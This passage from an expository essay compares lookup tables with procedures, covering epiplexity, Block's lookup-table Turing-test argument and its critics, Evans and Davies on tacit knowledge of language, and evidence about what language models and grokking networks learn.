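KT is also linked to circuits, which are fixed arrangements of simple logical operations. A theorem by Allender and colleagues, restated in the same paper, shows that if a table of yes-or-no answers has a low KT score, a fairly small circuit can reproduce it, and vice versa. A neural network that answers in a single pass is similar to such a circuit. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) discusses the research problem of finding the smallest circuit for a given table, called the Minimum Circuit Size Problem. Trying every circuit would work in principle, but the number of circuits grows too fast for this to be practical.

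Finzi and colleagues introduced the measure that comes closest to the situation of a network in training. They call it epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity. It starts from the description length L(M) + L(D|M) but admits only programs that finish within a time limit T. Let P* be the program that gives the shortest total for data X. Then

S_T(X) = |P*| and H_T(X) = E[log 1/P*(X)]

The length of the program, S_T, is the epiplexity. The remaining bits, H_T, are the time-bounded entropy, the part of the data that still looks random to an observer with that much time. E stands for the average over the possible data. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) describes epiplexity more simply as the amount of structure that the best model can extract within its limits on time and computing power.

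In Chiang's file, an observer with enough time to multiply needs only a short program, and for that observer the answers contain no randomness. An observer with less time might use heuristics, such as predicting the last digit from the last digits of the factors and the first digit from their rough size. Its program could be longer and would leave some digits unexplained. Storing a full table would rarely help, because an answer takes as many bits in the program as in the data, so storing it saves space only if it comes up more than once.

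The measure can also differ sharply from Kolmogorov complexity. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that stretches a small secret number into a long string of digits, so the string has low Kolmogorov complexity. But Finzi and colleagues prove that if the generator is secure, any observer with realistic time limits finds almost pure randomness in the string and almost no structure.

They also trained language models on cellular automata, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a rule sets each cell's new value from its old value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations, so the rule is a lookup table with eight one-bit entries. The models saw a row of 64 cells and had to predict it 48 steps later. They soon succeeded with rule 15, where there was little to learn, and made no progress with rule 30. With rule 54 they kept improving slowly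 and learned much more structure, although all three rules take 8 bits to state.

In a further experiment with rule 54, some models predicted the final row directly and others wrote out the rows in between. With little computing power, the direct models did better, and their descriptions grew longer as computing power increased. Above a certain threshold, the models that wrote out intermediate rows suddenly did better, and the best description shrank. Finzi and colleagues think the direct models had learned a growing number of moving patterns and the results of their collisions, while the others had learned to run the rule itself. If so, training found, without instructions, a way to use less storage by computing for longer. But the researchers infer this from how well the models predicted and how many bits it took to describe them, and examining the networks' internals would be a stronger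 test.

Even the order of the data can matter. The researchers trained models on chess games written either as the moves followed by the final board or as the final board followed by the moves. Both versions contain the same information, but working out the moves from the board is harder, and the models trained to do this had higher epiplexity. They later solved about as many chess puzzles as the other models but were clearly better at judging who was ahead.

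An observer who already has the program learns little from its output, just as a pupil who knows how to multiply gains little from reading the products of four-digit numbers. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies this to simulated market crises. A risk model without the simulator's source code can learn from the simulator's output, but the epiplexity of that output can collapse once the model has the code.

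Epiplexity is hard to measure because no one can search through all programs. Finzi and colleagues therefore restrict the search to neural networks and estimate the program's length from the training process. Their quick method typically gives an estimate several times larger than their rigorous one, but the two mostly rank datasets in the same order.

### A table inside a procedure

Long multiplication by hand needs both a table of single-digit products and a procedure for using it. To multiply 47 by 86, a pupil recalls 7 × 6, 4 × 6, 7 × 8 and 4 × 8 from the table. The pupil follows the procedure to pair the digits, place the results and carry, and gets 282 + 3,760 = 4,042. The same table is enough for numbers of any length.

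Some games for 1980s computers worked in the same way. *Times tables and nibble arithmetic* explains that the flight simulator Aviator stored the product of every pair of four-bit numbers (0 to 15) and combined these products to multiply 16-bit numbers. The space game Elite used a loop of shifts and additions instead, to save memory.

A wrong entry in a multiplication table causes more errors when the table is part of a procedure. In a list of all 100 million products of numbers up to 9,999, a wrong entry makes only one answer wrong. A pupil who uses long multiplication and believes that 7 × 8 and 8 × 7 are 54 will get a wrong answer whenever one number contains a 7 and the other an 8, which happens in about 23 per cent of those cases. The pupil's table is a lookup table for single digits, but its entries help to produce millions of answers when used to multiply larger numbers.

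How much to store is a matter of degree. *Derivation Depth as an Information Metric* (2026) measures how many layers of derivation separate a fact from a stored base. Facts in the base have depth zero, as all of Anna's products do. Ben stores only sums, so he needs several steps to derive 7 × 8. Adding the single-digit products to his base would reduce the depth of every long multiplication.

### What people do with the tables they know

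Psychologists broadly agree that people who know their tables recall most single-digit products from memory. *Neighborhood consistency in mental arithmetic* describes this memory as an associative network, in which related facts are connected. People answer small problems faster and more accurately than large ones, and do better with multiples of five. The order of the factors also matters. In data from a phone app, *Arithmetic on Your Phone* found that users answered 7 × 4 about 45 milliseconds faster than 4 × 7. Earlier research found the opposite pattern among speakers of Chinese in mainland China, who learn each product only with the smaller number first.

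Most errors people make in multiplication are multiples of one of the two factors. *Contribution of working memory in multiplication fact network in children* gives 24 as a typical kind of error for 7 × 4 because it is in the table of four, while 30 is in neither table. Wrong answers also tend to be close to the right one. This makes sense if people recall answers through connected facts, because a neighbouring entry can come to mind instead.

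A pupil who adds fours and stops one too early would also answer 28 to 8 × 4, and larger problems take longer to count. Such errors and slower answers are therefore weaker evidence for recall than they first appear.

Sapir-Yogev and Ashkenazi found in earlier work that a single-digit multiplication problem automatically activates others that share a digit with it. An ideal lookup table has no such connections between its entries. *Automatic activation of the shared-digit network* (2025) examined whether the same happens with harder products such as 3 × 17, which most people have to work out.

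Brain scans give some independent evidence of two processes. When Fresnoza and colleagues compared problems that volunteers said they had calculated with ones they said they had recalled, the calculated problems came with more activity in the upper parietal lobes and the recalled ones with more in the left angular gyrus. The comparison relies on people knowing how they got an answer. *Oscillatory electroencephalographic patterns of arithmetic problem solving in fourth graders* describes a study by Ischebeck and colleagues in which adults practised multiplication and subtraction. They became faster and more accurate at both, but activity in the left angular gyrus rose only for practised multiplication. The researchers concluded that people had switched to recalling the answers for multiplication, but for subtraction had become quicker at calculating them.

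Researchers still disagree about whether children become fluent by replacing their procedures with stored facts or by keeping the procedures, which become automatic. To test these ideas, Suárez-Pellicioni, Berteletti and Booth (2020), in *Early Engagement of Parietal Cortex for Subtraction Solving Predicts Longitudinal Gains*, scanned 46 children at age 11 and again two years later. Children whose parietal cortex was more active during subtraction at 11 later made larger gains in fluency. This fits the second hypothesis, at least for subtraction, so a very well-practised Ben could be as quick as Anna without having memorised the answers.

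## A lookup table large enough to hold a conversation

Anna's table works because her multiplication test has only 121 questions. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation the same way, by looking up each reply in a table. Block was arguing against an idea behind the Turing test, that anything that can reply sensibly to whatever people type is intelligent. In the test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

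Block's test lasts an hour. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in that time, so a huge team of programmers could in principle record every one in which the second speaker always replies sensibly. To keep the second speaker's character consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge's next sentence, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, and so on.

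This machine has a sensible reply to anything the judge could type, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers came up with every reply, including any clever puns.

Block's argument assumes that the machine can reply sensibly to any remark and that it is not intelligent. If both are true, replying sensibly is not enough for intelligence. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism.

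Most of the disagreement is about the second premise. A critic might object that any program's intelligence belongs to its programmers. Block answers that a machine with general methods of learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, just as children do even though their parents produced them. He compares his lookup-table machine to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. The games may be brilliant, but they are no evidence that this person can play chess.

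In a footnote, Block adds that the programmers are not essential. If the same recordings had come into existence by a cosmic accident, the machine would be just as unintelligent, because all it does is search a list. So the premise depends on how simple the processing is. Block admits that he cannot say exactly how rich the processing must be for intelligence, but he would call Martians intelligent even if their minds worked very differently from ours.

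### How large the table would be

Block roughly estimates how many hour-long conversations are possible. He takes from the psychologist George Miller a figure of 10³⁰ grammatical 20-word English sentences, and guesses that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation has 100 sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations.

A list of whole conversations repeats the same openings many times. Block also describes a smaller version, a branching tree that stores one reply to each thing the judge might say at each point. If the judge types 50 of the 100 sentences, the tree must cover (10¹⁵)⁵⁰ = 10⁷⁵⁰ sequences of remarks.

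Later estimates are much higher. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber notes that English is partly predictable, so it carries only about one bit of information per character, or five per word. At 200 words a minute, an hour of speech carries 60,000 bits, which allows 2⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible conversations, or about 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰.

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, limits the judge to messages of 500 characters, made up almost entirely of the 10,000 most common words. That leaves about 10³⁶⁷ possible messages and roughly 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of 50 messages, which is close to Shieber's figure. The agreement is partly luck, since Shieber counts likely English at speaking speed and McDermott counts nearly any string of common words.

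### Size as evidence

Block knew that the table was too big to build, but he argued that the machine only had to be logically possible. He was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and one conceivable exception is enough to refute a definition. He also speculated that matter might be infinitely divisible somewhere in the universe, which would let the recordings fit in a space the size of a head.

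Shieber rejects the speculation because, according to current physics, a region can hold only a limited amount of information, however finely its matter divides. But he grants that Block's machine is conceivable, and that passing a Turing test therefore doesn't logically prove intelligence. He asks instead what we could conclude about a machine in our universe that passed.

A complete table needs at least one bit for each possible conversation. If the judge's remarks carry *n* bits, there are 2ⁿ possible conversations. Shieber supposes that a bit could fit into a cube 10⁻³⁵ metres across, the scale at which physicists expect space to stop behaving smoothly. The observable universe could then hold fewer than 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he rounds up to 10²⁰⁰. 2ⁿ passes 10²⁰⁰ when *n* is about 665, after less than a minute of speech. Even if the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the table would cover only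 about four minutes of speech.

A memory as large as the universe would also take billions of years to deliver some of its answers. *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) therefore repeats the calculation, allowing for the time signals take to travel. Its supplement gives results for memories of several sizes. All but the last row assume the extreme storage density of the earlier estimate.

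| Memory | Longest test it could pass |
|---|---|
| As large as the universe, ignoring signal delays | 37 seconds |
| The best size once signals take time | 27 seconds |
| As large as the Earth | 25 seconds |
| One mile in radius | 23 seconds |
| One mile in radius, with a terabit in each cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

In 5.6 seconds, a person can say about 19 words.

A judge might happen to ask only questions that an incomplete table covers. Shieber accounts for this by treating the judge's questions as a sample. Suppose a machine can handle at most half of all possible conversations, and a judge tries *k* of them at random. The chance that it handles more than three-quarters of those is below e^(−k/16). This bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and less than 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000.

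The calculation holds only if the conversations are a random sample. If a judge keeps to a topic the programmers prepared the machine for, a good performance is weak evidence of how the machine would handle other topics. Shieber compares this to a rigged product demonstration, which can look very convincing. Small talk is also a poor sample, since a modest table could cover most greetings and remarks about the weather.

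Block considered a definition of intelligence that limits how fast a machine's resource demands may grow. He objected that such a limit is a condition on what happens inside the machine, so anyone who adopts it has accepted psychologism. Shieber agrees that it is a condition on the inside, but argues that a conversation can test for it, because a machine that exceeded the limit would need more memory than our universe could hold to pass. He and Block therefore disagree mainly about whether behaviour can be good evidence of intelligence, and less about what intelligence requires.

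Because the table is finite, a computer with enough memory could use it, so no theorem about what computers can calculate rules out a machine that converses like a person. The remaining question is whether a much smaller program could do the same. People can talk for decades using brains with about 10¹⁴ connections between neurons, so if the brain works by computation, such a program must exist, though this does not tell us how to write it.

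### Levesque's two books

In 1981 nobody could write a short program that held a conversation, so it was hard to compare such a program with the table. The computer scientist Hector Levesque used addition instead of conversation in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), a reply to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room. In Searle's thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following the rules in a book. Searle claims that the person could memorise the book and still not understand Chinese. Levesque argues that this depends on the kind of book.

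In Levesque's version, a person who cannot add is given a list of twenty ten-digit numbers and has to return their sum. One book he describes has ten billion chapters, each divided into ten billion sections, and so on for twenty levels. The reader turns to the chapter given by the first number, then the section given by the second, and continues through the list to reach a printed answer. Levesque agrees that this reader would not be adding, any more than someone who phones a friend for the answer.

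But the book would have 10²⁰⁰ entries, and Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10¹⁰⁰. Leaving out most of the entries would not help. If the book kept 10²⁰ entries, the chance that it contained a randomly chosen list would be 1 in 10¹⁸⁰.

The other book is a pamphlet. It contains a table of the 100 sums of two single digits, along with four short procedures for using it. To add 7 to 58, for example, the reader looks up 7 and 8, finds 15, keeps the 5 and carries the 1. The reader then looks up 1 and 5 and finds 6, so the answer is 65. The procedures apply this step to each column of the list, starting on the right and carrying digits to the left. They would work unchanged for lists of up to a hundred numbers, while the giant book has no entries for lists of more than twenty.

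Levesque claims that anyone who memorises the pamphlet has learned to add. Their knowledge of addition would be tacit, since they may never have heard of it or realised that the marks stand for numbers. He concludes that nobody could reliably produce the sums without being able to add.

The size of the giant book establishes little about how the reader gets the answers. Another pamphlet might have the reader convert the numbers to binary, add them and convert the result back. Levesque also considers a memory aid that stores the sums of all 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers, which was about the limit of what anyone could build when he wrote. With it, the reader would have little to do except keep a running total and deal with any extra digits. These methods all reach the same answers in different ways. One can call them all addition, but then "the reader must be adding" means only that the reader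 must be using some procedure that works.

### Is the table as simple as it looks?

Shieber and Levesque argue that a complete lookup table cannot exist, without defending its intelligence. McDermott questions whether such a table would be unintelligent if it did exist.

McDermott begins by asking where the replies would come from. If a huge number of actors had improvised them all in advance, the judge would in effect be talking to the actors with a delay, and McDermott would disqualify the machine for cheating. He proposes starting instead with a program that models Aunt Bertha's mind well enough to talk as she would, which much of cognitive science assumes is possible. Software that speeds up other programs often computes results in advance, and the same technique could turn this program into a table.

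For each possible first message, the software would work out the program's reply and what the program would remember afterwards. It would then do the same for every possible second message, and continue until it had covered the whole hour. The program would then have nothing left to calculate during the conversation and would have become Block's table. Each step is mechanical and leaves the program's answers unchanged, and McDermott sees no plausible point at which an intelligent program would lose its intelligence. He concludes that Block's argument does not rule out the table having the same mental states as the original program, with a lifespan of an hour.

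This weakens the claim that all the intelligence in the table must be its programmers', because a program could have supplied every reply. But the original program stores the name of Aunt Bertha's husband, Herb, in one place and consults it whenever he comes up. Converting the program into a table removes that record and leaves "Herb" in an enormous number of separate replies. As with Ben's procedure and Anna's table, one change to the record would alter many answers, but the replies in the table would have to be changed one at a time.

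Something could be lost even without a sharp boundary. Ben could turn his method into Anna's table by working out one product at a time, and there would be no particular product at which he stopped calculating and started recalling. Someone who thinks intelligence consists only in what a system can do will say that McDermott's table still has it, while someone who agrees with Block will say that it disappears gradually as the shared steps do. The thought experiment can't settle this, because its result depends on which view one already holds.

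### What could replace the table

A machine in our universe that can sustain a long conversation on any subject cannot be relying on a complete lookup table, so at least some of its parts must help produce replies to many different remarks. We cannot infer from this what those parts are or how widely they apply.

McDermott gives an example of a small change that could make the table much smaller. A judge says, "My name is Pradeep", and later asks the machine for the name. A complete table needs separate branches for Pradeep, Fred, Michio and every other name. A program that stored the name in one place and inserted it when needed could use a single branch for all of them. McDermott argues that defenders of Block's argument can't use such shortcuts, because a program with enough of them to pass the test would no longer be the trivial one they described.

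Block suggested that a hybrid of stored conversations and tricks like those in ELIZA might do as well as most people. ELIZA was a 1960s program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist. It looked for keywords, so if someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. That one rule applies to any number of sentences about fathers. The program was only about 200 lines long and still fooled people in short conversations, but it rarely fooled people for long if they set out to test it. A small program can therefore reuse its rules constantly without having a general ability to converse.

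A more successful machine might combine thousands of better heuristics with a large store of facts. It might handle 99 per cent of random conversations and still fail at nearly everything in some rare subject.

Block suggested that a procedure can be small and still arguably not be intelligent. His example is a computer that predicts what a person will type by calculating the movements of every particle in that person's body. It would solve the same equations over and over, so its memory would not have to grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. He made the same claim about a machine that simulates the processes in a person's brain or mind, but Shieber reports that Block later thought this went too far.

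The size argument is also much weaker on narrow subjects. There are 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers, and each sum fits in 11 bits, so a complete list of the sums takes about 1.1 megabytes. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, had plenty of room for that list, so its size does not show whether it was recalling the sums. A system too small to have a table for conversation may still have one for sums, capital cities or chess openings.

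### Language models and Block's machine

A language model has a finite number of possible inputs, so a table of all its answers exists as a mathematical object. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has used such tables as non-conscious substitutes for language models in an argument about consciousness. In *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious*, julianrdcosta objects that a table has no behaviour until someone builds it, and that the multiplication table makes building one look easier than it is. A circuit that calculates single-digit products needs roughly 1,500 transistors and a stored table of them needs roughly 3,000, so either would fit in a pocket calculator.

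Nobody could build a complete lookup table for a language model. If a model chooses among 100,000 tokens and takes 1,000 of them as input, the table needs (10⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ entries. In principle, McDermott's method would produce this table by running the model on every input and recording the result. The table would have low Kolmogorov complexity for its size, because the model's weights and a short program would be enough to generate it. The claim in julianrdcosta's title goes further than these numbers support. They imply only that a buildable substitute would need some procedure, not that having one makes a system conscious.

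The weights of a real model have far too little capacity to hold Block's table. A trillion parameters of 16 bits each take up 16 trillion bits. If each possible opening took only one bit, which is too little to store a reply, those bits could cover every opening of about 44 characters, or around nine words. Language models can continue sensibly for thousands of words.

Block's machine has a reply ready for every remark that anyone could make, but a model's training text contains only what has already been written. Even with a perfect copy of that text, a model that could only retrieve stored passages would have nothing to retrieve for most long conversations, because after the first few exchanges they are usually unlike any in the text. An actual language model can recite a famous speech from storage, but to reply to a new remark it has to use parts that also help it to answer others.

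## Two ways to know a language of one hundred sentences

A table of every English conversation would not fit in the universe, but anyone could memorise a table for a language of one hundred sentences. Some speakers could learn the language this way while others learned the words and how to combine them, and they would all say the same things. Because the table is so small, we cannot use the size argument against Block's machine to distinguish these speakers.

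The philosopher W. V. Quine raised a similar problem about grammar in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970). He imagined two grammars of English that allow exactly the same sentences, one in the style of Latin textbooks and the other a streamlined one by the linguist Otto Jespersen. Boys at one Danish school learn English from the Latin-style grammar, boys at another learn it from Jespersen's, and they all end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit what every boy says, just as the law of falling bodies fits a falling stone. But each grammar guides only the boys who learned it, because in Quine's view a rule guides people only if they know it and can state it.

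Most native speakers can state neither grammar. Noam Chomsky and his followers held that speakers nevertheless have one particular set of rules unconsciously in mind, and that linguists should find out which. Quine asked what evidence could show which set it was. If one grammar divides a sentence ABC into AB and C, and the other divides it into A and BC, asking speakers which division is right won't help, because linguists don't yet know what would make either one right. Quine conceded that the idea of unconscious rules would make sense if having them meant being disposed to do something in observable circumstances, beyond accepting or rejecting sentences.

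He did not think that people memorise English sentence by sentence. English speakers can produce an unlimited number of sentences, so they must have some method of building them. That argument fails for a language with few enough sentences to memorise.

### Evans's language

The British philosopher Gareth Evans described a language of 100 sentences in *Semantic theory and tacit knowledge* (1981). It has ten names and ten predicates, and every sentence joins one name to one predicate. Evans used letters for the words, but invented words are easier to follow. Suppose that "Zan" and "Bek" are names for John and Harry, "mip" means bald and "tol" means happy. "Zan mip" then means that John is bald.

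In *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, Wright (1986) compares two theories of what these sentences mean. The list theory has 100 axioms, or basic statements, one for each sentence, such as "Zan mip" is true exactly when John is bald, and "Zan tol" is true exactly when John is happy. The word theory has 21 axioms. Ten link each name to a person, ten link each predicate to a property, and a combining rule states that a sentence is true exactly when the person has the property.

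As with multiplication, the list is shorter than the word theory only when the language is very small. With two names and two predicates, the list needs four axioms and the word theory needs five. With a thousand of each, the list needs a million axioms and the word theory needs 2,001.

The two theories give the same answers for all 100 sentences. They also contain nearly the same information, because someone with only the list could notice that every sentence containing Zan is about John, and work out the meanings of the words from such patterns. The remaining question is whether one theory matches a speaker's internal workings better than the other.

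### What a speaker learns and loses together

Evans answered that a speaker tacitly knows the word theory if the speaker's understanding has the right causes. A speaker who tacitly knows that Zan refers to John has a disposition to judge certain sentences true exactly when John has the property the predicate expresses. These are the sentences that combine Zan with a predicate whose meaning the speaker also tacitly knows. Evans used "disposition" in a strong sense, to mean an underlying state that causes these judgements. A speaker correctly described by the list theory has 100 such states, while one correctly described by the word theory has only 20, one for each word. In the second case, understanding a sentence involves two states, and each state is involved in understanding ten sentences.

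Someone who learns by sentences has to meet all 100, but someone who learns by words and knows that the name comes first could learn the whole language from ten, as long as each came with its meaning and contained a new name and a new predicate.

The two kinds of speaker also forget differently. If a speaker who relies on words forgets "mip", they lose ten sentences at once, one for each name. If they also forget "Zan", they have lost 19, since "Zan mip" contains both words. A speaker who relies on a list can forget "Zan mip" and still understand "Zan tol" and "Bek mip". If this speaker forgot ten sentences at random, the chance that all ten shared a word would be about 1 in 870 billion.

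Evans could therefore answer Quine that the two theories agree about what a competent speaker says but predict different patterns as the speaker learns or loses the language. He thought that a good account of the speaker's brain would decide between the theories. Wright objects that researchers would rely on the patterns of learning and loss to decide which account of the brain to accept. He also points out that philosophers had been building theories of meaning for English without collecting any such data.

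### Davies's common cause

The philosopher Martin Davies turned Evans's idea into a general condition. If a theory uses one axiom to derive the meanings of several sentences, a single cause inside the speaker must produce the speaker's understanding of them all. As Heal (1994) describes it, the resulting account of tacit knowledge requires evidence of a separate element inside the person for each proposition in the theory, and the causal pattern among these elements must duplicate the theory's logical pattern.

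Davies also saw that patterns of loss can mislead. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), a post on a philosophy blog, retells an example from his 1987 paper. A speaker stores the meanings of all 100 sentences separately in a ten-by-ten memory. We can suppose that each row holds the sentences with one name and each column those with one predicate. The cells need two nutrients, one delivered along the rows and the other down the columns. If the supply to Zan's row fails, the speaker loses all ten sentences about John, just like someone who has forgotten the name, even though the memory contains only a list.

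To fix this, Davies also looked at how the speaker revises beliefs about meaning. Suppose the speaker learns that "Zan mip" is about James, not John. Someone with a single record for "Zan" can change it and will then understand all ten "Zan" sentences to be about James. In the nutrient-fed memory, the correction changes only one cell, so the other nine sentences are still about John.

| How the speaker stores the language | Sentences lost in one failure | Sentences changed by one correction to Zan | Sentences gained from one example of a new name |
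|---|---|---|---|
| A list | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A list in the nutrient-fed memory | 10, if a supply fails | 1 | 1 |
| Separate words and a combining rule | 10, if a word goes | 10 | 10 |

How speakers revise their understanding of the language can also distinguish theories that are much more alike. A third theory has 20 axioms because it builds the combining rule into the axiom for each predicate. Its axiom for "mip" states that any name followed by "mip" makes a sentence that is true exactly when the person named is bald. Forgetting a word has the same effect under this theory as under the one with 21 axioms. But the two theories differ if speakers learn, from a few sentences with "mip", that the language describes how people were yesterday. If the speakers then reinterpret all 100 sentences, they probably have a combining rule that they can revise separately. If they reinterpret only the ten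 with "mip", the theory with 20 axioms fits better. This is closer to Quine's original problem, since both theories consist of rules for words and neither is a list of sentences.

The blog post asks why another nutrient story couldn't defeat the revision test. Such a story might include a mechanism that copies each correction along the row, but this mechanism would have to replace John with James in every cell while leaving baldness and happiness alone, so it would be treating Zan as a word with its own meaning. It would then be much less clear that the speaker has only a list. The post also makes the more general complaint that Davies has not explained what makes a cause inside the speaker carry information rather than merely have effects, and that complaint still stands.

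### Is it knowledge?

Someone may accept all this evidence of structure and still deny that the speaker knows the axioms. Evans himself made the main argument for this, and Wright develops it with the example of a rat that has been sick after eating a certain food and now avoids it. Saying that the rat believes the food is poisonous adds nothing to saying that it avoids the food. But a person with that belief might keep the food away from their family, or eat a little each day to build up resistance, depending on what else they believe and want.

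A speaker who knows that "Zan mip" means that John is bald can use that knowledge in many ways, for example to tell a lie. The speaker's tacit knowledge of the word "Zan" seems to have only one use, which is to help them understand sentences containing it. Evans therefore denied that tacit knowledge is the same kind of state as ordinary belief or knowledge. He described it as "inferentially insulated from the rest of the subject's thoughts and beliefs".

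Wright goes further and asks why the evidence should favour the word theory at all. If a speaker loses ten sentences together, we could keep the list theory and add that a single brain state contributes to understanding all ten. This addition is a claim about causes and doesn't mention what Zan refers to. Wright also points out that Evans gives the speaker 20 states for a theory with 21 axioms. The extra axiom is the combining rule, and nothing in the speaker corresponds to it, because anyone with the right dispositions for names and predicates already combines them correctly. Davies's revision test gives the rule a role, because a speaker who has it can change all 100 sentences by changing the rule.

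Wright raised a related objection, that matching a theory to the causes shows only a sensitivity to the form of sentences. According to the blog post, the philosopher Alexander Miller replied that if we require a theory to deliver the right meanings, it is a theory of meaning whatever its axioms state. The post accepts this but still concludes that tacit knowledge "isn't any form of knowledge", because it has no connection with the speaker's reasons or concepts.

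This is a strong objection to the word "knowledge", but the speakers still differ. A list of 100 axioms with 20 notes about shared causes describes a different speaker from the same list without the notes. Anyone who adds the notes accepts that the speakers' working is different, in the sense used for Anna and Ben.

Wright's own proposal starts from homing pigeons. To explain how pigeons find their way home, a scientist might write a program that turns what a pigeon can sense into a direction to fly, and then investigate how the bird's body carries it out. The pigeon need not believe anything the program contains, and each item in the program need not have a separate state in the bird. This makes Heal's requirement of a separate element for each proposition look too strict, particularly for neural networks, where many items can share the same weights.

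### Tacit knowledge in language models

Davies argued in 1990 that networks which spread their information over many units cannot have tacit knowledge. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, uses his conditions to argue that language models can. There are three:

- The inputs and outputs must mean something.
- A common cause must produce the answers that belong together.
- The inputs that belong together must share some property that sets off this cause.

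Davies thought that networks fail the last condition because they represent the same word differently in different contexts. The pattern of activity for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs slightly from the one in "a cup of coffee", so there is no single pattern to trigger a common cause.

Budding proposes a weaker condition. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and similar words get similar lists. Budding argues that this is enough for the model to recognise related inputs and process them in similar ways, but concedes that it is hard to confirm that the processing is the same. For a single word, a model may come close to meeting Davies's stricter condition. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, explain that a transformer first gives each token a generic embedding and adjusts it to the context in later layers,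 so "coffee" starts with the same embedding in both phrases. The weaker condition is still needed for two different descriptions of the Eiffel Tower, which don't start with the same embeddings.

Budding's own example is a small network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". If all its answers about the Eiffel Tower have a common cause, changing that cause should change all of them without affecting its answers about the Brandenburg Gate. The main evidence that real models work this way comes from Meng and colleagues, who edited single facts in a language model in 2022. The edits usually carried over to paraphrases and mostly left unrelated facts alone. Budding calls this evidence preliminary, partly because a later team found that edits elsewhere in the model worked about as well.

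Even a perfect result of this kind would not rule out a lookup table of facts. Suppose a system stores the location of the Eiffel Tower in one entry and can find that entry from twenty differently worded questions. Changing the entry would change all twenty answers. The system reuses the entry across questions, but it still has a separate entry for each fact. By contrast, the record for Zan contributes to ten sentences that state ten different facts.

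Grammar is a closer parallel, since one rule covers many different sentences. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb has to agree with "keys" and not with the nearer word "cabinet". Millière and Buckner report that models trained only on text in which subjects stand next to their verbs still make the two agree when many words separate them, which resembles Evans's evidence from learning. Similar to his evidence from loss, a model got worse at agreement when researchers erased information about singular and plural from its activations.

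*Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990) presents an older view, from the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, that a rule-based theory describes an idealised part of a network's behaviour but does not explain it. On this view, a network could get nearly all of Evans's sentences right without having any part that corresponds to Zan. Behaviour alone could not refute this, so Millière and Buckner recommend intervening inside the network as well as testing it carefully from outside.

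*Meaning is use*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, takes up Budding's argument and concludes that language models have a genuine, non-human form of understanding. Budding's paper sets aside whether tacit knowledge justifies any stronger claim. In an interview for Cursor's *ChatGPT knows a lot, but does it have real knowledge?*, Budding acknowledges that tacit knowledge is a limited form of knowledge.

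Broersen (2025), in *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, argues that chatbots do not base what they say on the knowledge we attribute to them, and that more data and training would not change this. Broersen is not replying to Budding, and both could be right, since a model might have a common cause behind its answers about Paris and still not use the fact for many different purposes, as a person uses a belief.

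### Damaging a network that speaks the language

Evans's test is easy to apply to a network. A researcher could train a small network to give the meanings of 80 of the 100 sentences, making sure that every word appears among them, and test it on the other 20. A plain list would have no entries for those 20. If the network gets them right, the researcher can switch off its parts one at a time and record which answers fail together. If switching off a part makes only the ten sentences with Zan fail, that part matters specifically for Zan. If all 100 fail, the part may carry out the combining rule, or it may do something more general, such as producing the output.

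Real networks are messier than this, since unrelated sentences can share units and fail together. Budding also notes that several layers may do similar work, so removing one has little effect. And a network could resemble Davies's nutrient-fed memory, storing sentences separately even though they all depend on a part that holds no information about John.

Patching deals with this last possibility better than damage does. While the network processes "Zan tol", the researcher takes the part that seems to matter for names and replaces its activity with the activity it had on "Bek mip". If the part only supports the memory, the answer should stay the same or break down. If it carries the meaning of the name, the network should answer that Harry is happy.

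## A small network that learned clock arithmetic

Modular addition, or addition with wrap-around, is a task similar to Evans's grid of ten names and ten predicates, and researchers have studied the inner workings of networks that learned it. Ten o'clock plus five hours is three o'clock, because a clock starts again after 12. Addition modulo 113 works the same way with the numbers from 0 to 112, keeping only the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers to add, and researchers can train a network on some of them and test it on the rest.

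The network receives each number as a separate symbol, with no digits to carry. Nothing in the symbols shows that they stand for quantities or how they relate to one another. Filling in the missing sums is like completing a large Sudoku.

### Answers that arrive late

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported that a network trained this way can learn its training questions long before it can answer new ones. They trained a small transformer on half of the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly all the training questions right within 1,000 steps, but it had little success on the held-out half before step 100,000 and took almost a million steps to do as well on that half. The researchers called this grokking, after a science fiction word for deep understanding. According to Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language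 Models*, one researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before a holiday.

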